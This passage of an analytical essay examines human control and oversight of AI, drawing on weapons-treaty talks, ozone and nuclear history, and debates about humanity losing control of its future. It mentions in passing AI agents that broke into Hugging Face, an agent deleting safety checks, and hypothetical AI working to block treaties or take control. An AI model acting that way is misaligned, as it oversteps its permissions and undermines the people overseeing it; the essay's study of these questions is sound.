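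One difficulty with this account is that "relevant reasons" brings morality into the definition of control. An officer who commits a massacre with a perfectly obedient weapon responds to his own reasons and ignores the moral ones, but he still controls the weapon in the ordinary sense, which is why he is guilty. For this dispute, it seems better to ask whose reasons the system tracks. The pharmacy's system responded to the manager's request for speed, but not to the patients' interests or, presumably, to what the manager would have wanted on reflection.

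### Control and oversight are different jobs

Laws and company policies tend to use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood distinguish them by when they happen and at what level. They use "control" for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that are meant to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy. It detects failures, helps to repair them, or gives people a reason to avoid them next time. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to control, such as blocking a release after a test goes badly.

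The pharmacy's approval step is therefore an attempt at control, while an audit of last month's changes is oversight. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity was also oversight, because the company learned from it whom to notify but could not use it to undo what the agents had done.

The boundary between control and oversight is sometimes a matter of choice. Managers can treat an inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a factory line as part of the production system, which makes her a control, or as a separate check on it, which means she provides oversight. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, as long as managers write down what the inspector is supposed to catch and how she might miss it.

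How much human involvement makes sense depends on how fast the system works and how serious a mistake would be. The fuel injection in a car works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. When a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, checking afterwards may be enough, but a pharmacy needs to catch a mistake before the patient takes the tablets. Manheim and Homewood accept that in some settings no existing method gives meaningful supervision, even if a human is said to be in the loop.

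### False reassurance and misplaced blame

A weak approval step may be worse than none. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of algorithms in government, and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He thought the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of dealing with the faults. The pharmacy's manager might never have let an agent edit the ordering page unsupervised. She allows it because an engineer will check the edits, but the check is weak, so patients end up less safe than if nobody had promised her one.

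Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Under his proposal, a government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. This would rule out many existing arrangements but allow any supported by good evidence.

When something goes wrong, the overseer is also a convenient person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, a person with little control over an automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure. Investigators at the pharmacy would find the engineer's approval within minutes, but they might take much longer to find out who decided that 200 changes a day was reasonable.

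This doesn't excuse every overseer. If the engineer had been given an hour and clear documentation, and had still clicked without reading, she would deserve much of the blame. But her share of the blame depends on what she could have known and done, and her signature is poor evidence of either.

### Review that changes the result

Human review can still work, and Shaw and Nave's third experiment is the clearest evidence that its design matters. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent among the others. They also followed good advice slightly more often, at 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

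The improvement was large, but even with the bonus and feedback, people followed wrong advice more often than not. They solved 45.5 per cent of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent without the chatbot. The experiment changed payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered. Immediate feedback is easy to give on a puzzle, but the pharmacy's engineer might not hear about her mistake for weeks.

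Her employer could give her faster feedback by planting known faults among the agent's proposals and telling her which ones she missed. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, but slightly less trust might be better when an agent sometimes deletes safety checks.

Most of Bainbridge's remedies change the system the person works in. Operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. The computer could use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even if these are less efficient. The machinery should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure would unfold within seconds, the response must also be automatic. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Similarly, airlines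 train pilots in how the automation works and fails, and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally.

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the Soviet air defence forces when a warning system reported an incoming nuclear attack. He correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen attribute his judgment to his understanding of the machine's limits, and point out that he had 30 minutes to decide and the power to override it. They doubt that someone supervising a system that decides in milliseconds could do the same. Petrov had most of what the pharmacy's engineer lacked, though one case doesn't show how often other officers would have judged correctly.

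### The weapons talks at the end of 2026

For more than a decade, diplomats have discussed what human control of autonomous weapons requires. Once someone activates these weapons, they can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Governments decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

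On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented them the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with international law, and some detail on how people should exercise them. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

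In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for more. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a draft ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the time the weapon strikes. A weapon that attacks the bus anyway fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because its behaviour hasn't changed even though the reason for attacking has gone.

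Even governments that oppose new binding rules say they favour human control, so much of the argument is about who decides what counts as control. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Türkiye has a point about constant control, because a missile defence system that waited for a person to approve every shot might fire too late. But if states can choose their own methods, a state could have an officer approve a new target every twenty seconds and count that as human control.

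The review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, had opposed a mandate, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) said that Russia had blocked it. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations, and its ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

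The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, and are due to recommend by the end of that period whether it should be binding. Until then the general laws of war apply to these weapons, but no treaty specifies how much time, information or understanding an officer must have before a government can say that a human is in control.

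## Have humans ever controlled their technology?

The weapons talks ended without a mandate for binding rules, which is consistent with Edward Lee's argument in *Are We Losing Control?* that outlawing specific technologies, such as autonomous weapons, would not work. He thinks such laws wrongly assume that somebody designs a technology, decides what it will do, and could have decided otherwise. His alternative is a claim about history, so it can be checked against what people have managed to do with earlier technologies.

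### Boats and breeders

Lee uses the term "digital creationism" for the false belief that software is purely its programmer's own work, which he held for most of his 40 years as an engineer. He now compares this to taking credit for a bag of groceries and forgetting about the farms, the car and the economy that got it to him. A programmer adds a little code to a great deal that other people have written, using tools that other people have built, and Lee thinks those tools shape the result more than the programmer's decisions do. In his view, engineers are like a source of mutations, introducing variations while their surroundings determine which ones spread.

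Lee borrows an illustration from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about the fishing boats of Brittany. Every boat is a copy of an earlier boat. A bad one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and in that sense the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have designed Facebook in the same way, by using some features and ignoring others. *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2022), a set of slides for a summer school, adds that users differ from the sea because the technology changes them too. Facebook alters what its users want, and they then alter Facebook.

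The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives agriculture as an example of something that spread without anyone directing it, and the economist Robin Hanson argues that human values also drift without direction.

But people can still control an evolutionary process. A dog breeder can't design a dog or predict which puppies in a litter will be small, but she can reliably get smaller dogs over several generations by choosing which dogs to mate. Boatbuilders also no longer rely only on wrecks to find bad designs. Shipyards now test for the instability that sank the *Vasa*, a Swedish warship shown in Lee's slides that capsized on its first voyage in 1628.

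Alain's example of the boats therefore leaves open whether anyone selects on purpose. An AI developer selects on purpose, as a breeder does, when it rewards some outputs during training and penalises others. But once several developers compete for customers, their products also have to survive in the market, and nobody chooses which traits the market favours.

### Why technology gets harder to change

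The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a more sweeping claim in *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954. He argued that "technique" had become autonomous. By technique he meant any method that people adopt for its efficiency, whether a machine or a way of organising an office. Once people know the most efficient way to do something, he thought, they no longer really choose how to do it, because those who prefer a slower way fall behind.

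Ellul's argument is too strong, since people often forbid efficient methods. Speed limits make journeys slower, and laws against child labour deprived factories of cheap workers. But his argument helps explain why these restrictions are usually laws. A factory owner who gave up child labour alone might have lost business to competitors, whereas a law applied to all of them.

*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* summarises an argument from *Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, that people adopt a technology to improve their lives and end up dependent on it, with little say over what it does to them. The essay gives the example of armies that buy computer networks so that junior ranks can act more flexibly. Generals then can't resist using video links to command corporals. As fighting speeds up, military analysts advise handing more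 decisions to machines because people can no longer keep up. Everyone involved is acting freely, though an observer might suspect that a hostile AI was manipulating the army.

Winner also doubted that the intentions behind a technology explain its effects. American military money shaped the early computer, but hippies adopted it anyway. A famous story about New York overstates the role of intention. The biographer Robert Caro reported that the planner Robert Moses had ordered low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches to keep out buses carrying poorer people. Later researchers discredited the claim, though not the evidence of Moses's prejudices. The story was plausible because people tend to assume that somebody intended the effects of a design.

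Dependence makes a technology harder to control, but it does not always remove control. Lee asks in his slides what would happen if we had to shut down every computer on the planet. The result would presumably be catastrophic, so in that sense we can't switch them off, just as the bank that had laid off its staff could not switch off its model. But people can still gradually change a technology they depend on. Britain depends on electricity as heavily as any rich country, yet it went from getting about two-fifths of its electricity from coal in 2012 to closing its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

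The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such changes tend to come late. When a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission that, in the early 1900s, thought the most serious problem with the motor car was dust from untarred roads. By the time the worse problems were clear, millions of people could reach their jobs and homes only by car.

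This "Collingridge dilemma" may leave room for control, although it is often quoted as if it showed that control is impossible. Knowledge grows and flexibility shrinks over time, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and are still able to. Collingridge wanted people to prolong that period by preferring technologies that are easy to correct. By that standard, an AI model that only its developer runs is a better choice than one whose weights anybody can download.

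### Can anyone steer a society?

Even a correctable technology needs someone to correct it, and some sociologists doubt that anyone can correct a society. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec, who build on the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann described modern society as a collection of systems, such as law, politics and the economy, with no control centre. Each system reacts to events in its own way. If a government caps rents, for example, some landlords may accept less money while others sell their flats, so the result may not be what the government intended. Watson and Brezovec conclude that outsiders can "perturb" such a system but never command it, and they call control a fantasy. They recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways that fit its logic.

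Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks a lot like control. By their definition, someone who watches a system, changes the conditions it operates in, and reliably gets closer to a goal has control, though imperfect. They think the disagreement is mostly about whether to emphasise the limits of outside influence or the influence that remains. I would compare this kind of control to gardening, except that people, unlike plants, can learn about attempts to influence them and change their behaviour in response.

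People react to attempts to steer them, which makes the results less dependable. A central bank that raises interest rates, for example, has to account for traders who expected the increase. But some central banks usually bring inflation down while others usually fail, and it is hard to describe that difference without a word like "control". Whether anyone can steer a society therefore depends on the particular intervention and how reliably it works.

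Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, comes closer to this view in his essay for the Internet Governance Project. He distinguishes controlling machines from controlling societies, and counts coordination through languages, markets and institutions as human control, even though no single person directs it. This seems too broad if control means bringing about outcomes one has chosen. The price of bread results from millions of human decisions, but nobody chose it. A government that subsidises bread does exercise control, and Mueller treats such public policy as a high-level feedback mechanism. This mechanism works only when enough people dislike an outcome and their political institutions let them act together.

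Mueller concludes that worrying about AI escaping human control distracts from the people who deploy it and the incentives they face. He argues that a machine has no values of its own and could defy its programming only if it were alive, meaning able to preserve and reproduce itself without human help. When AI-powered drones attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020, the people who had built them and chosen their targets were responsible. This is a sensible account of responsibility, but people can be responsible for things they no longer control. Someone who lets a dangerous dog off its lead is to blame for the bites even if it won't come back when called. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not alive in Mueller's sense, but they still did things nobody had asked them to do.

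His distinction is more useful as a warning to engineers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can understand alignment apart from the society in which AI systems operate. It quotes Anthropic's observation that making individual agents more intelligent or better aligned does not automatically make them coordinate. Even if every company had excellent control of its own agents, only public policy might be able to change the combined effect of all the agents.

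### The ozone layer

The best evidence that public policy can change the course of a technology comes from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It initially required countries only to halve, roughly, their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments required rich countries to stop producing them by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

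A UN-backed scientific panel reported in January 2023 that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty covered. It expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

Chin and colleagues cite this as a working control loop on the scale of humanity, in which people sensed the damage, decided on a ban and carried it out. The loop also helped correct a later problem. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Within a few years, emissions had fallen again. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which fits Lee's remark that every turn changes the terrain, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

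The response was slow, however. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, and the Antarctic ozone layer will need most of a century to recover. The delay was tolerable because ozone loss causes harm gradually. A controller can learn from its errors only if it survives them, as Ashby's mouse shows.

### The bomb

Efforts to control nuclear weapons include both a failure and a partial success. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The Baruch Plan was never adopted,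 and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain this failure very well. The technology was new, only one country had it, and after Hiroshima nobody doubted what it could do. The two governments knew enough to act and could have done so fairly easily, but neither would go first because it didn't trust the other to follow.

Governments did better with narrower aims. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China continued, but the last atmospheric test was China's, in 1980. The effect can be measured in carbon-14, which nuclear explosions create. Its concentration in the air of the northern hemisphere had nearly doubled by the mid-1960s, then fell steadily as the oceans and plants absorbed it. But the three governments moved their tests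 underground, where most of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place.

The number of countries with nuclear weapons has also grown less than many people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, since many countries had little use for a bomb or could rely on an ally that had one. Mueller claims in passing that treaties and institutions have controlled nuclear risks. Treaties and institutions have reduced some of these risks, but people in every country still live with the possibility of a nuclear war they could do nothing to stop.

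### Why some restraints hold

The restraint on cloning people looks even more successful. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned human reproductive cloning, and the UN General Assembly called for a ban in a non-binding declaration in 2005. Nobody has produced a verified human clone. But this restraint has hardly faced a serious test. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed eggs, so an attempt with humans would have been difficult and cruel, and few people want a clone. A similar taboo failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

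Countries have had less success controlling climate change than ozone depletion. Chin and colleagues mention the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, as a case of humanity setting itself goals. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012, when the protocol's first period ended. CFCs were easier to control because a small number of companies made them and could sell substitutes, while almost every industry burned fossil fuels.

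AI has something in common with both. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses use through programming interfaces, according to a survey that Chin and colleagues cite. Three companies would be much easier to regulate than millions of chimneys. But businesses in almost every industry want AI, there is no harmless substitute, and scientists can't detect a downloaded model by measuring the atmosphere. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas by the end of the 1980s they agreed about the danger of CFCs.

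### States and corporations

People also have long experience of artificial agents more powerful than themselves. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that states and corporations are such agents. People built them to do what individuals could not. They outlive their members and make decisions no single member would have made. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man" in 1651. Chin and colleagues likewise say that a corporation can "want" to maximise shareholder value without being conscious.

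People have directed these agents imperfectly and sometimes hardly at all. The East India Company, which English merchants founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, acquired its own army and ruled much of India. The British Parliament began to supervise the company more closely in 1773, but the government took over its territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Parliament had the legal power to do this all along. The people of India had very little say in how either the company or the British government ruled them.

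Neither a company's charter nor an AI model's instructions can cover every case, and both companies and models may pursue a crude measure of success at the expense of the purpose it was meant to track. People can also come to depend on either too much to shut it down. But people can sometimes control an agent more powerful than they are, as electorates have done by removing governments.

But states and corporations are made of people. An official can refuse an order, an employee can leak a document, and soldiers can change sides, so these organisations' power depends on their members' cooperation. Members also supply knowledge that nobody writes down. Chin and colleagues give the example of "don't embarrass the company", a rule most employees follow without being told.

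In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a drinks tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, in which soldiers killed pro-democracy protesters. Many Koreans thought the slogan mocked the pro-democracy movement, and the chief executive lost his job over the scandal. According to the company's internal investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. The tool produced one, apparently without the background knowledge that would have made a Korean copywriter stop. Review by people who had that knowledge did not prevent the mistake. Seven of them reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, some without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards without sending it for approval.

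An AI company can also run another thousand copies of a model as soon as it has the computers, whereas an organisation that wants another thousand employees has to find and train them. The copies will all share the same faults, while each employee will have different weaknesses. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has been resilient because its many institutions tend to fail for unrelated reasons. Courts, elections and shareholder meetings developed over centuries to restrain organisations that move at the speed of their human members. They offer some reason to think people can direct powerful artificial agents, but little reason to think the same methods would work on AI.

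### Who did the steering?

Pew Research Center's *Themes from those who expect tech will not be designed to allow* (2023) collects comments from experts who were pessimistic about how much control people would have over AI-assisted decisions by 2035. One of them, the design scholar Peter Lunenfeld, went as far as Lee, writing that humans "rarely or never" had control of important decisions at any time in history. But he also expected "existing power structures" to take control of AI from the start, and those structures consist of people. His complaint is that most humans lack control, which is compatible with a few having a great deal.

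Ben Waber, who runs a company that analyses workplace behaviour, pointed out that leaders of organisations have for decades chosen the systems that calculate credit ratings or rank search results, and that the people affected have had little chance to question them. He thinks humans with power will go on controlling such systems. Pew Research Center grouped his comments with other pessimistic ones, so they don't show what experts in general believe, but the history supports him. Three governments negotiated the 1963 nuclear test ban, and people living downwind of the test sites, who had been breathing the fallout for years, had no part in the negotiations.

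Another contributor, the Brazilian law professor Cláudio Lucena, thought a grave event might lead to some steps towards oversight, but expected automation to advance anyway with only mild adjustments. Shocks have sometimes led to larger changes. Governments tightened the rules on CFCs after scientists found the ozone hole, and Britain took direct charge of India after a rebellion. These cases give some hope that people could correct AI after a serious accident, but only if the accident leaves them able to do so.

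Lee writes at the end of *Are We Losing Control?* that "we can nudge the process", and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. He suggests educating the public, and using incentives and penalties to influence how people use technology and how companies design it. These measures would be pointless if people did not have at least partial control. The essay's abstract makes a milder claim than its conclusion, that humans have "much less control than we think". The history supports that milder claim, but not "never", or Lee's claim that outlawing specific technologies won't work, because governments outlawed CFCs and manufacturers almost entirely stopped making them.

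## If control was never complete, can it be lost?

The prior-control objection depends on Lee's stronger claim, that humans never had control. Written out as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can lose only what they have.
2. Humans never had control.
3. Therefore, humans can't lose control.

The conclusion follows only if "control" means the same thing in every line.

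Humans never had complete control of AI, so they can't lose complete control, but they could still lose whatever control they have. Similarly, nobody sees perfectly at every distance and in every light, yet people still go blind. None of the main definitions of loss of control assumes that anyone has complete control today.

Now suppose "control" means partial control. The conclusion would then be very good news, because AI would have no human influence to take away. But it is hard to believe that humans never had any, given that OpenAI has shut down models and governments have eliminated nearly all CFCs. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano called people's thinking and talking about the future they want "a powerful force that is able to steer our trajectory". He did not measure this force, but he expected it to weaken as machines developed other ways of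 reasoning. *The choice transition*, an essay about which forces shape history, is more cautious about human influence. It notes that today's world, with its nuclear weapons and social media, is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. But it also cites the eradication of smallpox, and it treats people's poor foresight and coordination as matters of degree.

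The argument that humans can't lose control they never had uses "control" in two senses, which is easy to miss. People accept that humans never had control because they are thinking of complete control, then take comfort in a conclusion about the partial control humans do have.

The objection is much harder to dismiss if its defender grants that humans control particular machines and chemicals, and claims only that they have never controlled the general direction of history.

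| What "control" means | Is it true that humans never had it? | What follows if they can't lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete control | Yes | Very little, since the warnings don't depend on it |
| Partial control over AI systems and other technology | Probably not | Most warnings about loss of control would be mistaken |
| Control over the general direction of history | Plausibly, at least until recently | Warnings about "losing control of the future" need rewording |

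### How to measure a loss of partial control

Political scientists have a way to measure partial influence. Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) gives the formula as p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>, where p<sub>1</sub> is the probability that B does something if A acts and p<sub>2</sub> is the probability if A doesn't. By this measure, a village that dances for rain has no control over the weather if rain is just as likely when nobody dances.

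One can adapt this to control by comparing how likely an outcome is when people work for it with how likely it is when they work against it. Suppose the outcome is that human teachers still run most of a country's schools in 20 years. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Chance if people work for it | Chance if people work against it | Difference made by trying |
|---|---|---|---|
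| At first | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Later | 51% | 50% | 1 point |

In this example, complete control would be a difference of 100 points, so people never had it. But they have lost 29 of their 30 points, or about 97 per cent of the control they had.

Someone who looked only at results might not notice the loss of control. If people pushed for human teachers throughout, their chance of getting them would fall from 70 to 51 per cent, and that drop could be mistaken for bad luck. The country might even keep its human teachers after losing nearly all its influence over whether it did.

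The objection that people had nothing to lose holds only if the difference was zero from the start. A smaller difference means people have less to lose, but it can still fall to zero, whether it starts at 5 points or 30.

This measure has limits. Nobody can observe both probabilities, because a country goes through the next 20 years only once, whereas engineers can test many times whether an operator can shut down a model. The result also depends on which options are compared. Dahl compared acting with not acting, and if human teachers had a 60 per cent chance when nobody did anything, his version would at first give the people who want human teachers only 10 points. Each figure also covers only one outcome. Parents might lose control over who teaches their children while gaining control over the diseases their children catch, and there is no agreed way to add the two together.

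The phrase "if people work for it" is also a problem, because some people will want human teachers and others won't. The 30 points therefore describe what people could achieve if they acted together. If they never do, their actual influence may be close to zero. The measure also takes people's goals as given. If AI systems changed what people wanted, people could keep all 30 points and use them to pursue goals they would once have rejected.

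### Nobody chose agriculture

Ben Garfinkel noticed that people worried about misaligned AI were talking less about a quick extinction and more about "humanity losing control of its future". In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that this idea needed clarifying because humanity has, in a fairly strong sense, never controlled its future.

Garfinkel points out that over the past ten thousand years, no one decided that settled farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would become more complex, or that slavery would become common. Nor did anyone choose the rise in disease, or stricter social hierarchies and divisions between men and women. Nobody seems to have chosen the modern world either, or even really understood the change that produced it. The future may be no different. In his view, the most serious attempt to describe a possible future in detail is Robin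 Hanson's *The Age of Em*, about a society of computer copies of human minds, and most people today would reject many features of that society. Garfinkel argues that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or societies drift substantially at random, though he allows for exceptions such as the early Christians, who had a fairly lasting influence.

Garfinkel attributes these changes mostly to technology and the economy. For example, to a significant degree, people's values changed after they took up farming, rather than people taking up farming because they had come to approve of slavery. One commenter replied that culture matters too, since vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries. Garfinkel accepted the example, but guessed that without technological and economic change, societies in 1000 AD would have differed less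 than half as much from those of 10,000 BC as they did.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how competition may have spread agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land, so it could support larger populations. When those populations grew and fought hunter-gatherers over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or start farming. Most people would probably not have chosen this, since early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity.

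Individual families presumably did choose to plant crops, so the example shows how many local choices can add up to a result that nobody chose. It is weaker evidence about what people can do now, because Stone Age people could not have coordinated across continents. Assadi also mentions modern choices that seem to go against competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although they might grow richer by relaxing the rules, and some constitutions and religious practices have lasted a very long time. But this freedom may be temporary. People today have far more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every practice that puts a group at a disadvantage. If both conditions ended, competition might again determine more of what happens.

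### Three clearer warnings

Garfinkel proposes three clearer versions of the alarm about AI, each describing what could happen if people "mess up on AI". Unlike Lee, he isn't trying to dismiss the alarm.

In one version, even the most powerful individuals have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them. He compares this to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have almost as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had 20,000 years ago, but much less over their own lives. The objection that human control was never complete does not affect this warning, because hunter-gatherers could decide where to look for food and whom to avoid even though they could not steer history.

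Another version is that people in the future may be unusually dissatisfied because a larger share of their preferences than usual goes unmet. Strictly speaking, this is about satisfaction rather than control. If the chance of having human teachers were 95 per cent when people worked for it and 94 per cent when they worked against it, those who wanted human teachers would probably be satisfied but would have almost no control.

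The remaining version is that humanity may miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating closely and then locking certain things in. Garfinkel adds that missing it would be bad only if the people who took control would choose a better future than would otherwise come about.

Garfinkel believes all three are conceivable without misalignment, meaning even if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend. He compares a missed chance to coordinate over AI to the Baruch Plan, which failed much more because of politics than because of how engineers had designed the bomb. Of the three, the loss of influence by even the most powerful people is the hardest to imagine without misalignment, because someone must be giving the obedient systems their orders. It could still happen if every leader had to follow an AI system's advice or lose to a rival who did.

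In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is the power it would give to those who have it, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI system implausible.

One commenter on the forum accepted Garfinkel's point but did not see it as a reason to doubt technical research on alignment. Garfinkel replied that he mostly meant it as a way to understand the world better. But he added that someone who had thought solving alignment was nearly enough to give humanity control might now expect less from alignment research and more from work on coordination. This seems right, but alignment still matters, because misaligned AI could make losing control much more likely even if humanity could also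 lose control without it.

### Today's people or people at any time?

Another commenter thought that AI threatened control in a new way. Even if it didn't kill everyone, it could allow futures that people today would endorse much less than the future humans would otherwise choose. Garfinkel agreed, but said the same was true of agriculture by the standards of hunter-gatherers. He thought the results of AI could be much worse by today's values than the results of farming were by hunter-gatherers' values, partly because human biology limits what people value and AI systems need not share those limits. But whether the outcome will be worse is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose it.

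The commenter then realised that they had been using "humanity" to mean the people alive today, while Garfinkel meant the people alive at any given time. Control by one group can reduce control by the other. *The choice transition* quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who argued that if any generation could make its descendants into whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker. If people today instructed AI systems to preserve their values for ever, they would gain enormous control over the future, and their grandchildren would have very little control over their own lives.

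### Losing the chance of control

Two replies to Garfinkel defend the warning without claiming that humanity has ever controlled its future. According to one, misaligned AI may cause humanity to lose the *potential* to control its future. This avoids the prior-control objection, because people can lose a potential they have never used. A child who inherits a farm has never run it, but if her guardian gambles it away before she grows up, she has lost something valuable.

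But the child's prospects are clearer than humanity's. In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi discusses three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban unwanted practices that bring a military or economic advantage. Separate states could agree to avoid such practices and keep to the agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors.

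If at least one of these conditions is necessary, an unchosen future is at least as likely as all of them failing. For example, suppose someone gives each condition a 50 per cent chance, assuming that any earlier ones have failed. The chance that all three fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance for each, it would be 0.8 per cent. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate, but concludes that people would have to be very confident about the future to dismiss this possibility. The figures also leave out the risk that a perfectly coordinated humanity would choose badly because it failed to foresee the consequences. Assadi doubts whether people could ever know enough to avoid this.

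It is also unclear who would have this control. Assadi would count humanity as choosing its future if some group of humans decided the goals of the AI systems that then ran the world. A dictator and fifty advisers could meet that condition while everyone else had no say. If humanity lost its potential for control in this sense, most people might not lose any chance of controlling their own lives.

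The other reply makes the stronger claim that AI will now take control one way or the other, so shaping this change is humanity's first and last chance to have any control. The commenter concedes that this is less likely than the claim that AI is one chance among several, but considers it so much more important that people might be justified in basing most AI risk work on the assumption that it is true.

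It isn't obvious that AI will take control. According to *The choice transition*, some agent or coalition will very likely be able to steer the long-run future deliberately at some point. But that could be a group of people who use AI to see further ahead and reach agreements, a combination of people and AI systems, or even a democracy with well-informed voters.

The claim that there would be no second chance isn't obvious either. In 1946, a supporter of the Baruch Plan could have called it the last chance to control the bomb. The plan failed, but the partial test ban followed 17 years later. AI may be different because an AI system might work to prevent the next treaty, which a bomb can't do, but this needs its own argument. The importance of the claim can't make up for a lack of evidence, because anyone can make an improbable claim seem decisive by raising the stakes far enough.

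### Nobody's control and a rival's control

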